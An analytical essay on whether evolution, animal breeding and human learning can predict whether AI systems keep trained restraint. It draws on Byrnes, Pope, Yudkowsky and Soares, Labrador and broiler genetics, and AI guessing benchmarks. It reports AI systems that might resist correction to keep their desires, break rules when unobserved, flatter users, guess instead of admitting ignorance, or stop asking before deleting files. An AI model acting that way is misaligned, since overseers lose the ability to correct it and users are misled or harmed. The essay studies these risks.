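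An agent that values its restraint has a reason to protect it from its future self. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. He expects AI systems to protect their desires by default, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. For example, someone campaigning against nuclear weapons would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think such refusals are inevitable, because people are often happy with how their desires change as they get older.

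The same tendency would make a mistaken restraint hard to correct. One commenter on *Deep Deceptiveness* worried that a system with a considered wish to be helpful might respond to an order to stop by saying it had thought about the matter and disagreed. Byrnes agreed that any wish that a system endorses carries this risk unless it includes a wish to accept correction. Developers would therefore have to get that wish nearly right before they could rely on it to fix anything else.

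People may not be a reassuring model for AI restraint. The commenter dxu doubts that human values reliably stay good under reflection, because there are many ways to reflect and someone who goes wrong may have no way to recover. A reply on the same page points out that a similar worry applies to future generations of people, whose values will also change.

Byrnes is more impressed by how well human compassion lasts. He imagines that an all-powerful being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, so far away that nobody would ever know. He wouldn't press it, but an AI system might if its rewards had depended only on behaviour its trainers could see, because it would have learned from many smaller cases that breaking rules brings more reward when nobody notices.

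To explain the difference, Byrnes proposes that people learn compassion when other people are physically present, and that this learning pauses when the learner is alone. The compassion still operates in private, but experience there doesn't wear it away. Developers might likewise keep training from changing some of an AI system's desires in certain situations. Byrnes doesn't regard this as a solution, because the system would still have to apply its old desires to new things, and nobody knows how it would interpret them.

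He also says that thinking about the aliens' suffering would be as immediately and truly unpleasant as stubbing his toe. If he cared only about avoiding that unpleasantness, he could press the button and then take a drug to forget the aliens, just as an agent that avoids only its stop signal would mute the signal and continue.

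## Is evolution a fair guide to gradient-based training?

Whether an AI system would press Byrnes's button depends on what training has made it care about, the aliens themselves or only its own discomfort. Researchers can't yet determine this by inspecting a system's weights, so some look for clues in how evolution produced human minds. Yudkowsky and Soares do so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their critics reply that evolution and gradient-based training differ too much for one to be evidence about the other.

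### Sugar, sucralose and contraception

The book's argument begins with food. Among our ancestors, people who liked sweet things tended to get more energy, which helped them survive and raise children, so selection favoured a taste for sugar. The taste was a *proxy*, something that usually accompanied what selection favoured but wasn't the same thing. Then people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. Similarly, sexual desire used to lead to children fairly reliably, but people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

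Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system trained to be helpful will likewise end up wanting things that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. They expect that once the system has new options, it will pursue these things in unhelpful ways that nobody can predict. In Lawfare's summary, even training that selects for helpful and honest systems could produce "strange and surprising goals" that lead to dangerous behaviour in new environments.

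*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why selection favored proxies. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. Genes that made people care about nutrition itself would have had to supply a concept of health, knowledge of which foods are healthy, and a link from that knowledge to people's preferences. It was much easier for genes to build taste buds and connect them to an existing reward system.

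Other animals rely on similarly crude cues. Squirrels hoard nuts from an urge, perhaps without knowing that the nuts will feed them in winter. A few studies suggest that they lose more than 70% of what they hide. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but they have ignored visible leaks that engineers had made silent.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that gradient descent also tends to pick whichever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour right away. In their example, training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and some seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which persisted even when a user was at risk of psychosis. A system that wanted to help people would have praised them only when praise was likely to help.

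They add that the training data may fit two aims equally well. If people reward answers they find helpful, a system could learn to do what helps or what makes people say it helped. More data of the same kind wouldn't favour one over the other.

Sucralose is a weaker example than contraception, which directly separates sex from reproduction. Sucralose satisfies the taste for sweetness without supplying energy, but many people now consume too many calories, and replacing sugar with sucralose probably doesn't lead them to have fewer children.

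### The leap in human ability

Soares also used evolution to argue for the sharp left turn. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects that argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that human ability leapt ahead because of a peculiarity of evolution that AI training doesn't share.

In most species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies. Only genes carry information forward, and selection changes them slightly. Humans began to avoid this loss by passing on knowledge through culture. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one for evolution. Even if culture preserved only a ten-thousandth of what people learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

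AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large network and keep the result, rather than running a billion learning steps, deleting what was learned and keeping only a small change to the program. Pope therefore thinks AI systems have no comparable gain to make from keeping learning that used to be lost. He accepts that progress could still speed up sharply, for instance if AI systems do AI research, but he regards that as a different process, which developers can study by experiment.

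In a later exchange with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. Suppose, to give it some numbers, that someone sees a 20% chance that optimisation in general tends to produce sharp left turns. If there is such a tendency, human history was almost certain to include one. What matters is how likely human history would have been *without* the tendency:

- If it would have been almost impossible, as Pope takes Soares to assume, then our history raises the estimate from 20% to nearly 100%.
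- If it would have been almost certain anyway, as Pope believes, then the estimate stays at 20%.
- If it would have had a 50% chance, the estimate rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or about 33%.

Mowshowitz thought Pope's standard was too strict, because it would rule out most arguments from past cases if applied elsewhere. He also imagined a world in which civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes. People in that world would surely find their history reassuring about AI, he argued, so ours should be at least a little worrying. Pope replied that such a world would contradict almost everything he believes about how optimisation produces ability, so he couldn't say what he would conclude there.

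Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, questioned the biology, arguing that animals pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the nerve cells respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees the same action, which should make imitation easy. If so much could already pass between generations, the lack of a channel may not have held our ancestors back. Culture may instead have started a second kind of evolution, among ideas, and nobody understands how that happened well enough to rule out an equivalent in AI. A commenter objected that imitation is a much weaker channel than speech, which can also convey why a method works.

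Kulveit's doubts weaken Pope's argument without rescuing Soares's. If nobody knows why human abilities took off, nobody knows whether the cause applies to AI.

Byrnes accepts much of Pope's case but thinks it leaves something out. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he points out that progress requires people to judge which ideas are right and build on them, as well as pass ideas on. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even without any new data. An AI system that could do the same in every field would keep finding options its developers never considered.

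This dispute matters for how much warning developers would get, but it has little bearing on whether a planner keeps the limits it already has. A swimmer can delay the urge to breathe by over-breathing for 15 seconds, whatever the reason for humanity's rise. Even an AI system that improved slowly and predictably could learn to get around a trained reluctance.

### Did selection have a target?

Other critics dispute the claim that people have departed from what evolution selected them for. Kaj Sotala argues that selection never had a single fixed target. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured trait can change. Light-coloured peppered moths were once the norm in England because birds had trouble seeing them. When soot blackened some cities, selection favoured dark moths there, and when the air became cleaner it favoured light ones again. In contrast, when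 someone trains a network to classify pictures, the correct answers stay the same throughout training.

Sotala also thinks contraception is a poor example of people abandoning an evolved aim. People limited family size long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by infanticide, which killed about a fifth of children among the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay. Selection gave people a desire for children along with many other desires, and people have always weighed these against each other. Most still want children, and in a 2022 survey only 22% of people neither had nor wanted any. On this view, training an AI system to care about human welfare is like selecting people to care about their children, and that concern has lasted rather well.

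The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that selection favoured whichever colour helped moths survive and reproduce, so the colours were not arbitrary targets. Survival and reproduction therefore describe the target better than either colour does. He added that the argument about AI depends only on drives staying the same while their results change. Sotala agreed with that version, but he objects to the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to depart from its training beyond recognition.

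*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), by peralice, defends people's record on other grounds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that hardly anyone cares about their genes as such. But selection acts on heritable traits, not on DNA molecules themselves, so an animal that made a few extra copies of its DNA in every cell would gain nothing by it. Most people want there to be future people like themselves, which peralice counts as wanting roughly what selection favours.

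Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), where he estimates that there are more than 10,000 times as many copies of human genes as one would expect for a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out for that reason.

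A commenter answered with an imaginary gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than others, while each copy slightly reduces the offspring of the whole species. The gene would spread through the population even if it drove the species to extinction, and a gene with the opposite effects would disappear. Selection therefore favours genes that become more common *relative to others*, so a large population does not prove that people do what selection favours. Cannell replied that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

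Even if he is right, the size of a population is weak evidence of whether its members have kept a particular limit. A company could judge its chatbot a success because it has many users, even while its flattery harms some of them. Byrnes makes a related point about Ev, his imaginary designer of human drives. We can't say whether Ev would be pleased with modern people, because she is fictional and several different aims could have led her to the same design. But they would certainly surprise her, and developers who rely on a trained limit want to avoid that kind of surprise.

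Sotala's evidence that people keep their evolved drives is also relevant to limits, but it is only partly reassuring, because a feeling can persist without still protecting what it used to protect. For example, people still stop eating when they feel full, but if the food is soft and energy-dense, they have eaten more calories by then.

### What developers can do that evolution could not

In a 2025 review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill wrote that the analogy gives laypeople a rough idea of AI training but misleads them about how hard it is to give an AI system the right aims. Animals were never designed to keep maximising their fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas developers want an AI system's good behaviour to last in such conditions. They can observe a system in many settings, including ones chosen to make it misbehave. They can shape an individual mind in fine detail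 and, at least partly, look inside it. They can also train away a general desire to multiply or gain power, which selection strongly favours.

Natural selection can only compare whole organisms by how many descendants they leave, whereas gradient-based training adjusts each weight in a network separately. Pope calls gradient-based training "whitebox" optimisation and says it gives better control than "blackbox" methods, even when the people using it don't know how the system works inside.

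That advantage could shrink, because AI systems now often reason at length before they answer, and developers can reward them for the answer alone. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether this makes training more like evolution, since only the result of a long, unsupervised process counts. Another commenter thought the likeness was limited. Developers can also train on the reasoning itself, whereas selection can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. And the network doesn't start each problem from scratch, so it keeps whatever it has already learned about human values.

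Jeremy Gillen, who defends the book, thinks MacAskill has criticised only part of its argument. As he reads it, the comparison with evolution shows that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. That alone would mean only that careless people shouldn't build powerful AI. The book also claims that developers will find some of the resulting faults hard to spot or fix, and that some faults will appear only after a system has reflected on and corrected itself, or built other AI systems. The book's pessimism depends on all of these claims together.

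Gillen also objected that MacAskill was describing the whole process of developing an AI system, whereas the analogy concerns what a single training run produces. Another commenter found this unfair, arguing that few readers would take the book's claim so narrowly and that, if it is that narrow, the book should explain what happens when developers examine a system and adjust it. Gillen answered that examining and adjusting won't be enough if faults are hard to see and repairs often fail in new situations.

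This disagreement is about how well developers can find and repair faults. Evolution can't settle it, because natural selection involves no inspection. An obvious weakness of testing is that it may not show how a system would act if it had real power. A commenter illustrated this with a general who might rebel. You could give him one battalion at a time, or try to trick him into thinking he could seize power. The first test doesn't show what he would do with an army, and he may see through the second.

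Byrnes also doubts the value of tests before release. He has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind, yet he has little idea what people will be like in the distant future. He thinks continued supervision makes a bigger difference, because developers needn't leave their systems alone as Ev left humanity. But supervision helps only while people can follow what a system is doing, and he expects people to build systems that work out new things without human help.

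Peralice concludes that people should stop arguing from evolution altogether. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when nobody had anything like today's AI systems, but researchers can now train a system, put it in unfamiliar situations and see what it does. Similarly, it may be sensible to use past wars to estimate the casualties of the next war, but not those of a war already under way, because even poor reports from the battlefield are better evidence.

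A commenter replied that the worry never depended on evolution. A system could score well in training in many different ways, and the score doesn't show which. Evolution is one example of this, perhaps the main one.

Where researchers can test an AI system directly, the results should count for far more than an analogy, as peralice rightly argues. Not all of those results are reassuring, as the flattering chatbots show. The analogy deserves more attention for Gillen's late-appearing faults, which might not show until a system can examine and change itself. Human minds have begun to do that, so they offer at least one example. But a single example from a different process can show only that such faults are possible, not how likely they are.

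### Learning within one life

Several critics would rather compare AI training with what a person learns in one lifetime. Pope points out that each brain learns afresh from its own experiences and rewards, so selection didn't train people in ancient Africa and then release them into the modern world. A person born 100,000 years ago and a person born today are like two separate training runs on different data. Differences in their behavior are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show what happens when one trained system meets new conditions.

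Mowshowitz didn't find this comforting, because if people's values depend so heavily on the details of their experience, the same may be true of AI systems, and developers keep changing the training data and methods. Pope found the reply baffling, since he couldn't see where else a system's values would come from.

His objection applies to comparisons between our ancestors and us, but most human cases of override and muting happen within one life. Someone who starts taking semaglutide at 50 is one trained system in new conditions, because they have had the same appetite for decades and change it when a new option appears.

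Learning within a lifetime also resembles AI training more closely than evolution does. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* notes that networks in the brain start out partly random, change through many small local adjustments, learn by both prediction and reward, and take in a lot of language. In this comparison, the brain's built-in rewards correspond to the rewards that developers choose, and a person's values correspond to what the AI system ends up wanting.

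Some human limits, such as the aversions to violent acts and to sex with siblings, seem to come at least partly from this kind of learning. The criticisms of evolution as a guide to gradient-based training therefore apply less to these limits than to hunger or breathlessness.

Lifetime learning gives a more hopeful picture in one respect, because people often value particular things in the world, such as their friends, more than the reward itself. Byrnes observes that he has no wish to take cocaine, although a simple theory of reward would predict that people want whatever stimulates their reward system most.

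But he thinks this holds better for individuals than for societies. Over generations, people have invented ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl, all of which appeal to human drives more directly than what came before. A single lifetime may be too short to show what a set of drives leads to when planners have a long time to find ways to satisfy them. AI systems that invent quickly might go through a comparable change much sooner.

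The comparison has other gaps. Children have innate social drives, and Byrnes doesn't think current training gives AI systems human-like ones by default. Children also learn from far less text than large language models do. Parents can reward and punish a child, but they can't adjust individual connections in the child's brain or restore an earlier version of it. No child has grown up able to rewrite its own mind, either. Pope makes only a modest claim for human learning, and says that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar.

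### Crude cues and learned concepts

The criticism most relevant to trained restraint is Peralice's argument that no set of genes could reliably produce an adult who wants something highly abstract, whatever their upbringing. Some people do adopt abstract aims, so a brain can hold them. Evolution's failure to instill such an aim therefore tells us little about whether developers can, because developers train the equivalent of the brain. Their task would be equivalent to evolution's if they chose only a program's general design and a few settings and hoped that good values followed, which nobody is trying to do.

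Most human stop signals rely on cues that the body can detect without understanding them, such as acidity in the blood or a stretched stomach. Genes may be able to specify some more complex cues, such as what a snake looks like. But they couldn't have specified "stop before you faint" or "don't have children with anyone who shares your harmful gene variants", because those instructions mean nothing to a brain that hasn't yet learned about fainting or genes.

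A language model, by contrast, already has concepts such as harm and consent when developers train it to hold back from certain actions, because its training text includes court judgments, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt when someone treated them badly. A commenter on Byrnes's review considers this a major reason for optimism, since developers can describe what they want in far more detail than Ev could with a few drives for food and comfort. Another commenter adds that concepts apply to new situations better than sensations do.

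This reverses the order of events in Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation. The squirrel's ancestors needed food in winter before any squirrel could have understood winter, so selection had to work through an urge. Developers can add restraint after a model understands what it is meant to avoid. Selection couldn't have shaped our taste for sugar to account for sucralose, but if training attaches restraint to a concept, the restraint may even cover actions that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against anyone making one.

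An agent can have a concept without caring about it. People now understand genetic fitness, but very few have made it their aim. A chatbot may be able to distinguish helping someone from pleasing them and still give pleasing answers, if training rewarded that. Gradient-based training might attach restraint to the concept of harm, because the model already has that concept, or to a surface feature such as the delete command, because that is enough to earn the reward.

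An assistant that avoids only the delete command is like the beaver that ignores a silent leak. Its restraint depends on a crude cue even though it knows more, so the human evidence about crude cues applies to it. Evolution offers much less guidance about an assistant whose restraint is attached to the concept of harm. Byrnes notes that evolution never locked in particular learned concepts as permanent goals, so there is no historical precedent for how well such goals would survive repeated rethinking. The nearest human examples are limits that people adopted for themselves, and those have a mixed record. The medic in Vietnam intended to keep his limit, but several governments abandoned their limits on landmines.

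## Selective breeding: Labradors, broiler chickens and their appetites

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than evolution is, because developers choose what to reward, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour. If someone bred people to be friendly and *corrigible* (willing to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the range of behaviour people show today. He thinks the breeding might keep working far beyond present human abilities if the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully.

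A post on the forum LessWrong compares breeders, who control the conditions their animals live in, with AI developers, who choose a system's training text and tasks. Dogs are an encouraging case, because they have lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But the writer isn't sure that a superintelligent dog would be safe, because it might replace us with owners who were better at looking after dogs.

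A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, objected that selection shapes only the traits being tested. Tigers are bright orange because deer and antelope struggle to tell orange from green, and tigers were not selected to be hard for people to see. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got the faces they wanted, along with breathing problems. AI systems can vary in many more ways than dogs can, so the staff member expects more such surprises. Another commenter answered that developers also have far more control than breeders, who could not breed a dog to speak English, because developers can specify billions of examples of what they want.

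In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer Hendrycks, who argues that competition will make AI systems selfish. They point out that dogs also meet Hendrycks's conditions for natural selection, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Developers still have this control over AI systems, because they decide which ones to build and release. AI systems that began copying themselves without supervision would be feral, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous.

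They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people breed some dogs to be vicious and an army might do the same with AI. Breeders can also change an animal without meaning to, which Darwin called unconscious selection. In a passage Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A stop signal isn't visible, so breeders could easily weaken one without noticing.

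### Foxes bred for tameness

The closest thing to Christiano's breeding programme began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment for decades. The researchers regularly tested how each young fox reacted when a person offered it food and tried to stroke it. They bred only the tamest, usually no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes, so any change had to come from breeding.

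Trut put the friendliest foxes, which whimpered for attention and licked people's hands, in an "elite" class. This class included 18% of the pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by 1999. The researchers also bred a second line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became very hostile.

In 2019, Kathryn Lord and colleagues criticised how other scientists had used Belyaev's fox experiment. Belyaev hadn't started with wild foxes, because his animals descended from foxes that farmers in eastern Canada had been breeding since the late nineteenth century. Foxes on the Canadian farms already had white patches and other traits that people had attributed to selection for tameness. This weakens the popular claim that breeding for tameness alone produces a set of dog-like features. It affects the claim that the foxes became tamer much less, since Trut measured that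 from one generation to the next.

Breeding can therefore make animals more restrained towards people if someone tests for restraint in every generation. But the foxes became less likely to bite partly because breeding had weakened their fear, which is also a stop signal. This does a fox little harm on a farm, but a wild fox that trusted people might walk up to a hunter.

### Labradors that want more food

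Organisations that breed assistance dogs also select for behaviour. According to *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers*, about 60% of the dogs they evaluate graduate from training, and 65 to 77% of those that don't graduate fail because of behavioural problems. By selecting dogs that train well, these organisations may also have selected for larger appetites.

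In *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene Is Associated with Weight* (2016), Raffan, Dennis and colleagues examined three appetite genes in 15 obese and 18 lean Labradors to find out why the breed is so prone to obesity. Ten of the obese dogs, but only two of the lean ones, were missing 14 letters of DNA from the *POMC* gene. A copy of the gene with this deletion can't produce two signalling molecules, β-MSH and β-endorphin. β-MSH reduces eating by acting on receptors in the brain.

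Among 310 pet Labradors, each copy of the deletion was associated with an extra 1.9 kilograms of body weight and a score about 10 percentage points higher on an owner questionnaire about behaviour around food. The researchers also compared a general sample of British Labradors with the breeding stock of an assistance-dog organisation. The last row below shows what one would expect in the breeding stock if dogs inherited their two copies of the gene independently.

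| Labradors | No copies of the deletion | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sample (383 dogs) | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Assistance-dog breeding stock (81 dogs) | 23% | 64% | 12% |
| Expected in the breeding stock | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The deletion accounted for 12% of all copies of the gene in the general sample and 45% in the breeding stock. Raffan and colleagues suggest that because trainers reward puppies with food, dogs with the deletion may be easier to train and more likely to be chosen. The unusually large number of dogs with exactly one copy may also be a sign of selection.

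This is only a hypothesis, because the researchers didn't test whether puppies with the deletion learn better. A breeding colony may descend from a few dogs, and if one of them carried the deletion, it could have become common by chance, which geneticists call *drift*. *Cross-species studies implicate the melanocortin 3 receptor* gives a reason to take drift seriously. It describes a damaging mutation found in 48% of the copies of a related gene in pet Labradors. Dogs with that mutation are lighter than others and no more motivated by food, so a damaging mutation can become common in a breed without making dogs hungrier.

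In a larger genetic study, *Canine genome-wide association study identifies DENND1B as an obesity gene*, Wallis, McClellan and colleagues (2025) combined 16 genetic variants into a score for obesity risk and found that assistance dogs scored higher than other Labradors. They say the difference could be due to genetic drift or to inadvertent selection for food drive. The *POMC* deletion had no statistically significant link with body fat among the 241 pets in their main analysis, perhaps because it was uncommon in that group and has only a modest effect.

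The deletion seems to affect hunger between meals more than fullness during them. In *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger due to β-MSH and β-endorphin*, Dittmann, Lakatos and colleagues (2024) showed Labradors a sausage three hours after a meal, then sealed it in a plastic box with holes. Over the next five minutes, dogs with the deletion spent more time with the box and less time resting or exploring the room.

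In another test, the researchers gave dogs tinned food every 20 minutes until they left some or brought it back up. Dogs with and without the deletion ate similar amounts, 1.9 kilograms on average, about twice what they needed for a day. This test may have missed a real difference. Of the 16 dogs without the deletion, 9 vomited or regurgitated, compared with only 1 of the 12 with it, so the dogs with the deletion may have tolerated large meals better.

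The deletion also reduces the amount of food a dog needs. Dittmann and colleagues measured resting energy use in flat-coated retrievers, a related breed in which the deletion is more common, and found that dogs with two copies used about 25% less than dogs with none. A normal ration is therefore too much for such a dog, even though it seems hungrier than other dogs. Researchers have since found a *POMC* mutation in northern Europeans that also disrupts β-MSH and increases obesity (Alex and Raffan, 2025, *Man's Best Friend an Unlikely Ally in the Fight Against Obesity*).

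Owners can make up for a dog's weak restraint. Wallis and colleagues found that Labradors with a high genetic risk of obesity were leaner when their owners strictly controlled their food and exercise. Dogs at low risk tended to stay at a normal weight whatever their owners did.

### Broiler chickens

Broilers are chickens raised for meat. Breeders have selected them mainly for rapid growth, more breast muscle and efficient use of feed, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. Broilers reached market weight in 10 to 12 weeks in the 1950s and now reach it in 5 or 6.

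Better feed could explain some of that change, so Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised old and new strains on the same modern feeding programme. The University of Alberta keeps chickens descended from commercial birds of 1957 and 1978, which nobody has bred for faster growth since. According to The Poultry Site's *Growth, Efficiency and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978 and 2005* (2014), the researchers raised 180 chicks of each of these strains and 180 of a 2005 commercial strain. The University of Alberta reports that after 56 days, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. Breeding had made the 2005 birds more than four and a half times as heavy as the 1957 birds at the same age.

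A bird that stops eating early can't grow that fast, so selection for growth may also favour birds that are slow to feel full. *Decreased expression of the satiety signal receptor CCKAR* (Dunn, Meddle and colleagues, 2013) found evidence of this in the receptor for CCK, a fullness hormone that people also have. The researchers crossed broilers with a slower-growing egg-laying strain and bred the descendants for 16 generations, mixing the two strains' genes, which helped them work out which stretches of DNA affected growth.

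One such stretch lay near the gene for the CCK receptor. At 12 weeks, birds with two copies of the high-growth version were 6.5 to 19% heavier than birds with none. They also had less of the receptor in the brain and gut. To test whether this affected appetite, the researchers injected eight birds of each type with CCK, a hormone that normally reduces eating, and measured how much they ate in the next half hour. The high-growth birds were resistant to the hormone.

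This stretch of DNA explained less than 5% of the variation in weight among the crossed birds, so it accounts for little of broilers' growth. The high-growth version also occurs in traditional breeds, so it can't be entirely a product of the modern meat industry. Dunn and colleagues think people may have selected it early in the domestication of chickens. The high-growth birds had higher levels of a brain signal that promotes eating, but *Regulation of Agouti-Related Protein and Pro-Opiomelanocortin Gene Expression* says it is unclear whether the shortage of receptors causes this.

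Birds raised for meat don't live long enough for overeating to do its full damage. Their parents carry the same genes but must survive to breed, and the parent flocks in Zuidhof's study were 46 weeks old. *Fighting Fat With Fat* explains that excess fat harms breeding birds' fertility and welfare, so farmers restrict their feed. *Gastrointestinal distribution of chicken gastrin-cholecystokinin family transcript expression* calls this the "broiler-breeder paradox". The ration keeps the birds fertile but leaves them hungry for long periods. Researchers have considered bulky, high-fibre feed, which would let the birds eat more without taking in as much energy.

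Breeders made chickens fatter by accident when they selected for growth, according to *Fighting Fat With Fat*, and later reversed part of this by refining what they selected for. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* reports that the body fat of breeding birds has fallen by about half in 30 years, through both selection and stricter rationing. But these birds still need rationing, so making them leaner hasn't given them a sense of fullness that farmers can rely on.

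### How selection changes a trait nobody measures

For example, suppose a breeder chooses parents 500 grams heavier than the flock's average, and offspring inherit 40% of the difference. The next generation will be 0.4 × 500 = 200 grams heavier. Suppose also that the genes responsible for each extra 100 grams make a bird 1% less sensitive to fullness. Sensitivity will then fall by about 2% per generation, and after 20 generations the birds will have lost about a third of it (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

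The breeder never measured fullness, and no generation would look very different from the last. A breeder who did measure it could choose birds that were both heavy and sensitive to fullness, if any existed, though growth would probably improve more slowly.

Something similar could happen to an AI system. Suppose developers reward a coding assistant only for the number of tasks it finishes. An assistant that stops to ask before deleting files will finish fewer tasks, so training will tend to make it ask less often. The developers may see only that it has become more useful. OpenAI avoided this with Codex by also rewarding restraint, but it could do so only because it had noticed the destructive actions.

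Gradient-based training makes smaller and better-aimed changes than breeding does, because it adjusts each weight separately. A breeder chooses between whole animals, each with thousands of genetic differences that arose by chance, and gets whatever comes with the desired trait. The *POMC* deletion may have spread just because a successful ancestor happened to have it, and training is less likely to spread a fault in this way.

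The same precision could weaken a useful limit faster. Breeders had to wait for birds with a weak sense of fullness to appear, whereas training can directly reduce any hesitation that lowers the score. But if developers notice the problem, they can change the reward and retrain the system, or return to an earlier version, without waiting for generations of offspring.

Dogs and chickens also can't plan changes to their own appetites. A Labrador may work out how to open the kitchen bin, but it can't decide that it would be better off less hungry and look for a drug to reduce its appetite. Breeding is therefore evidence about which limits training might leave in an AI system, but not about what the system would do with those limits once it could reflect on them. If a system found that training had weakened one of its limits, it might strengthen that limit again, as people do when they take semaglutide,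 or it might choose to leave it weak.

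## How restraint holds up in present AI systems

Researchers can put an AI system in a tempting situation and count how often it holds back, whereas breeders never measured the limits they weakened. These test results vary widely between models, and sometimes between two settings of the same model.

### Admitting ignorance

Many tests encourage language models to guess rather than decline to answer. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses none, guessing can never lower the score. To discourage guessing, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely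 to give a wrong answer than a right one.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

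| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B | – | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

Knowing more doesn't make a model better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. The tiny LFM3-1.7B rarely guesses. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

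Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 51%.

These rates don't show why a model guesses. It may not detect that it lacks the answer, in which case it has no stop signal to override. Or it may detect this and answer anyway, because training rewarded answers. A high rate can be compatible with good judgement. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance of being right to its answer to each of 100 questions, and answers them all. If 60 are right and 40 wrong, its net score is 20 points higher than if it had declined every question, but its hallucination rate is 100%.

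If Gemini 4 Carbon's two settings differ only in how long the model reasons, training can't explain why the rate was higher at high effort. Perhaps longer reasoning sometimes leads the model to answer when it would otherwise have held back. Researchers could learn more by asking models how confident they are before they answer, because a model that is confident in its wrong answers lacks the signal, while one that reports doubt and answers anyway has it but doesn't act on it.

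### Stopping at enough

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave language models a task much like eating to maintain energy balance. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten runs of 100 steps for each task.

The most revealing task required the model to keep two bodily quantities near their targets. At each step it saw both readings, which also changed randomly, and chose how much of a resource to consume for each. If a reading was 3 units below its target, for example, the model should consume about 3 units, and if the reading was above the target it should consume nothing. The model also received a written report of its rewards, which fell if a reading strayed too far in either direction. The resources were unlimited and the two quantities were independent, so the model never had to neglect one to maintain the other.

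Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the models often did well at first, but then began to consume far too much for one quantity and sometimes stopped correcting the other. In some cases a model increased its consumption at every step. Models that went wrong in this way usually didn't recover, although some runs succeeded to the end.

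Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control. They had more trouble when they could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals, with each extra unit for a goal worth less than the one before. The best strategy was to balance the goals, but the models often put everything into one. Telling them explicitly that balance was beneficial helped a good deal, though it didn't prevent every failure.

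The models gained nothing by consuming too much, and their rewards were falling as they did it, so this failure differs from the one Soares predicts, in which a planner overrides a limit because it gets in the way of a goal. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may start copying its own recent actions instead of responding to the current readings. They also suspect that training simply adds different goals together, which can favour putting all effort into one of them, as in the earlier calculation for an agent with two aims. They haven't tested either explanation.

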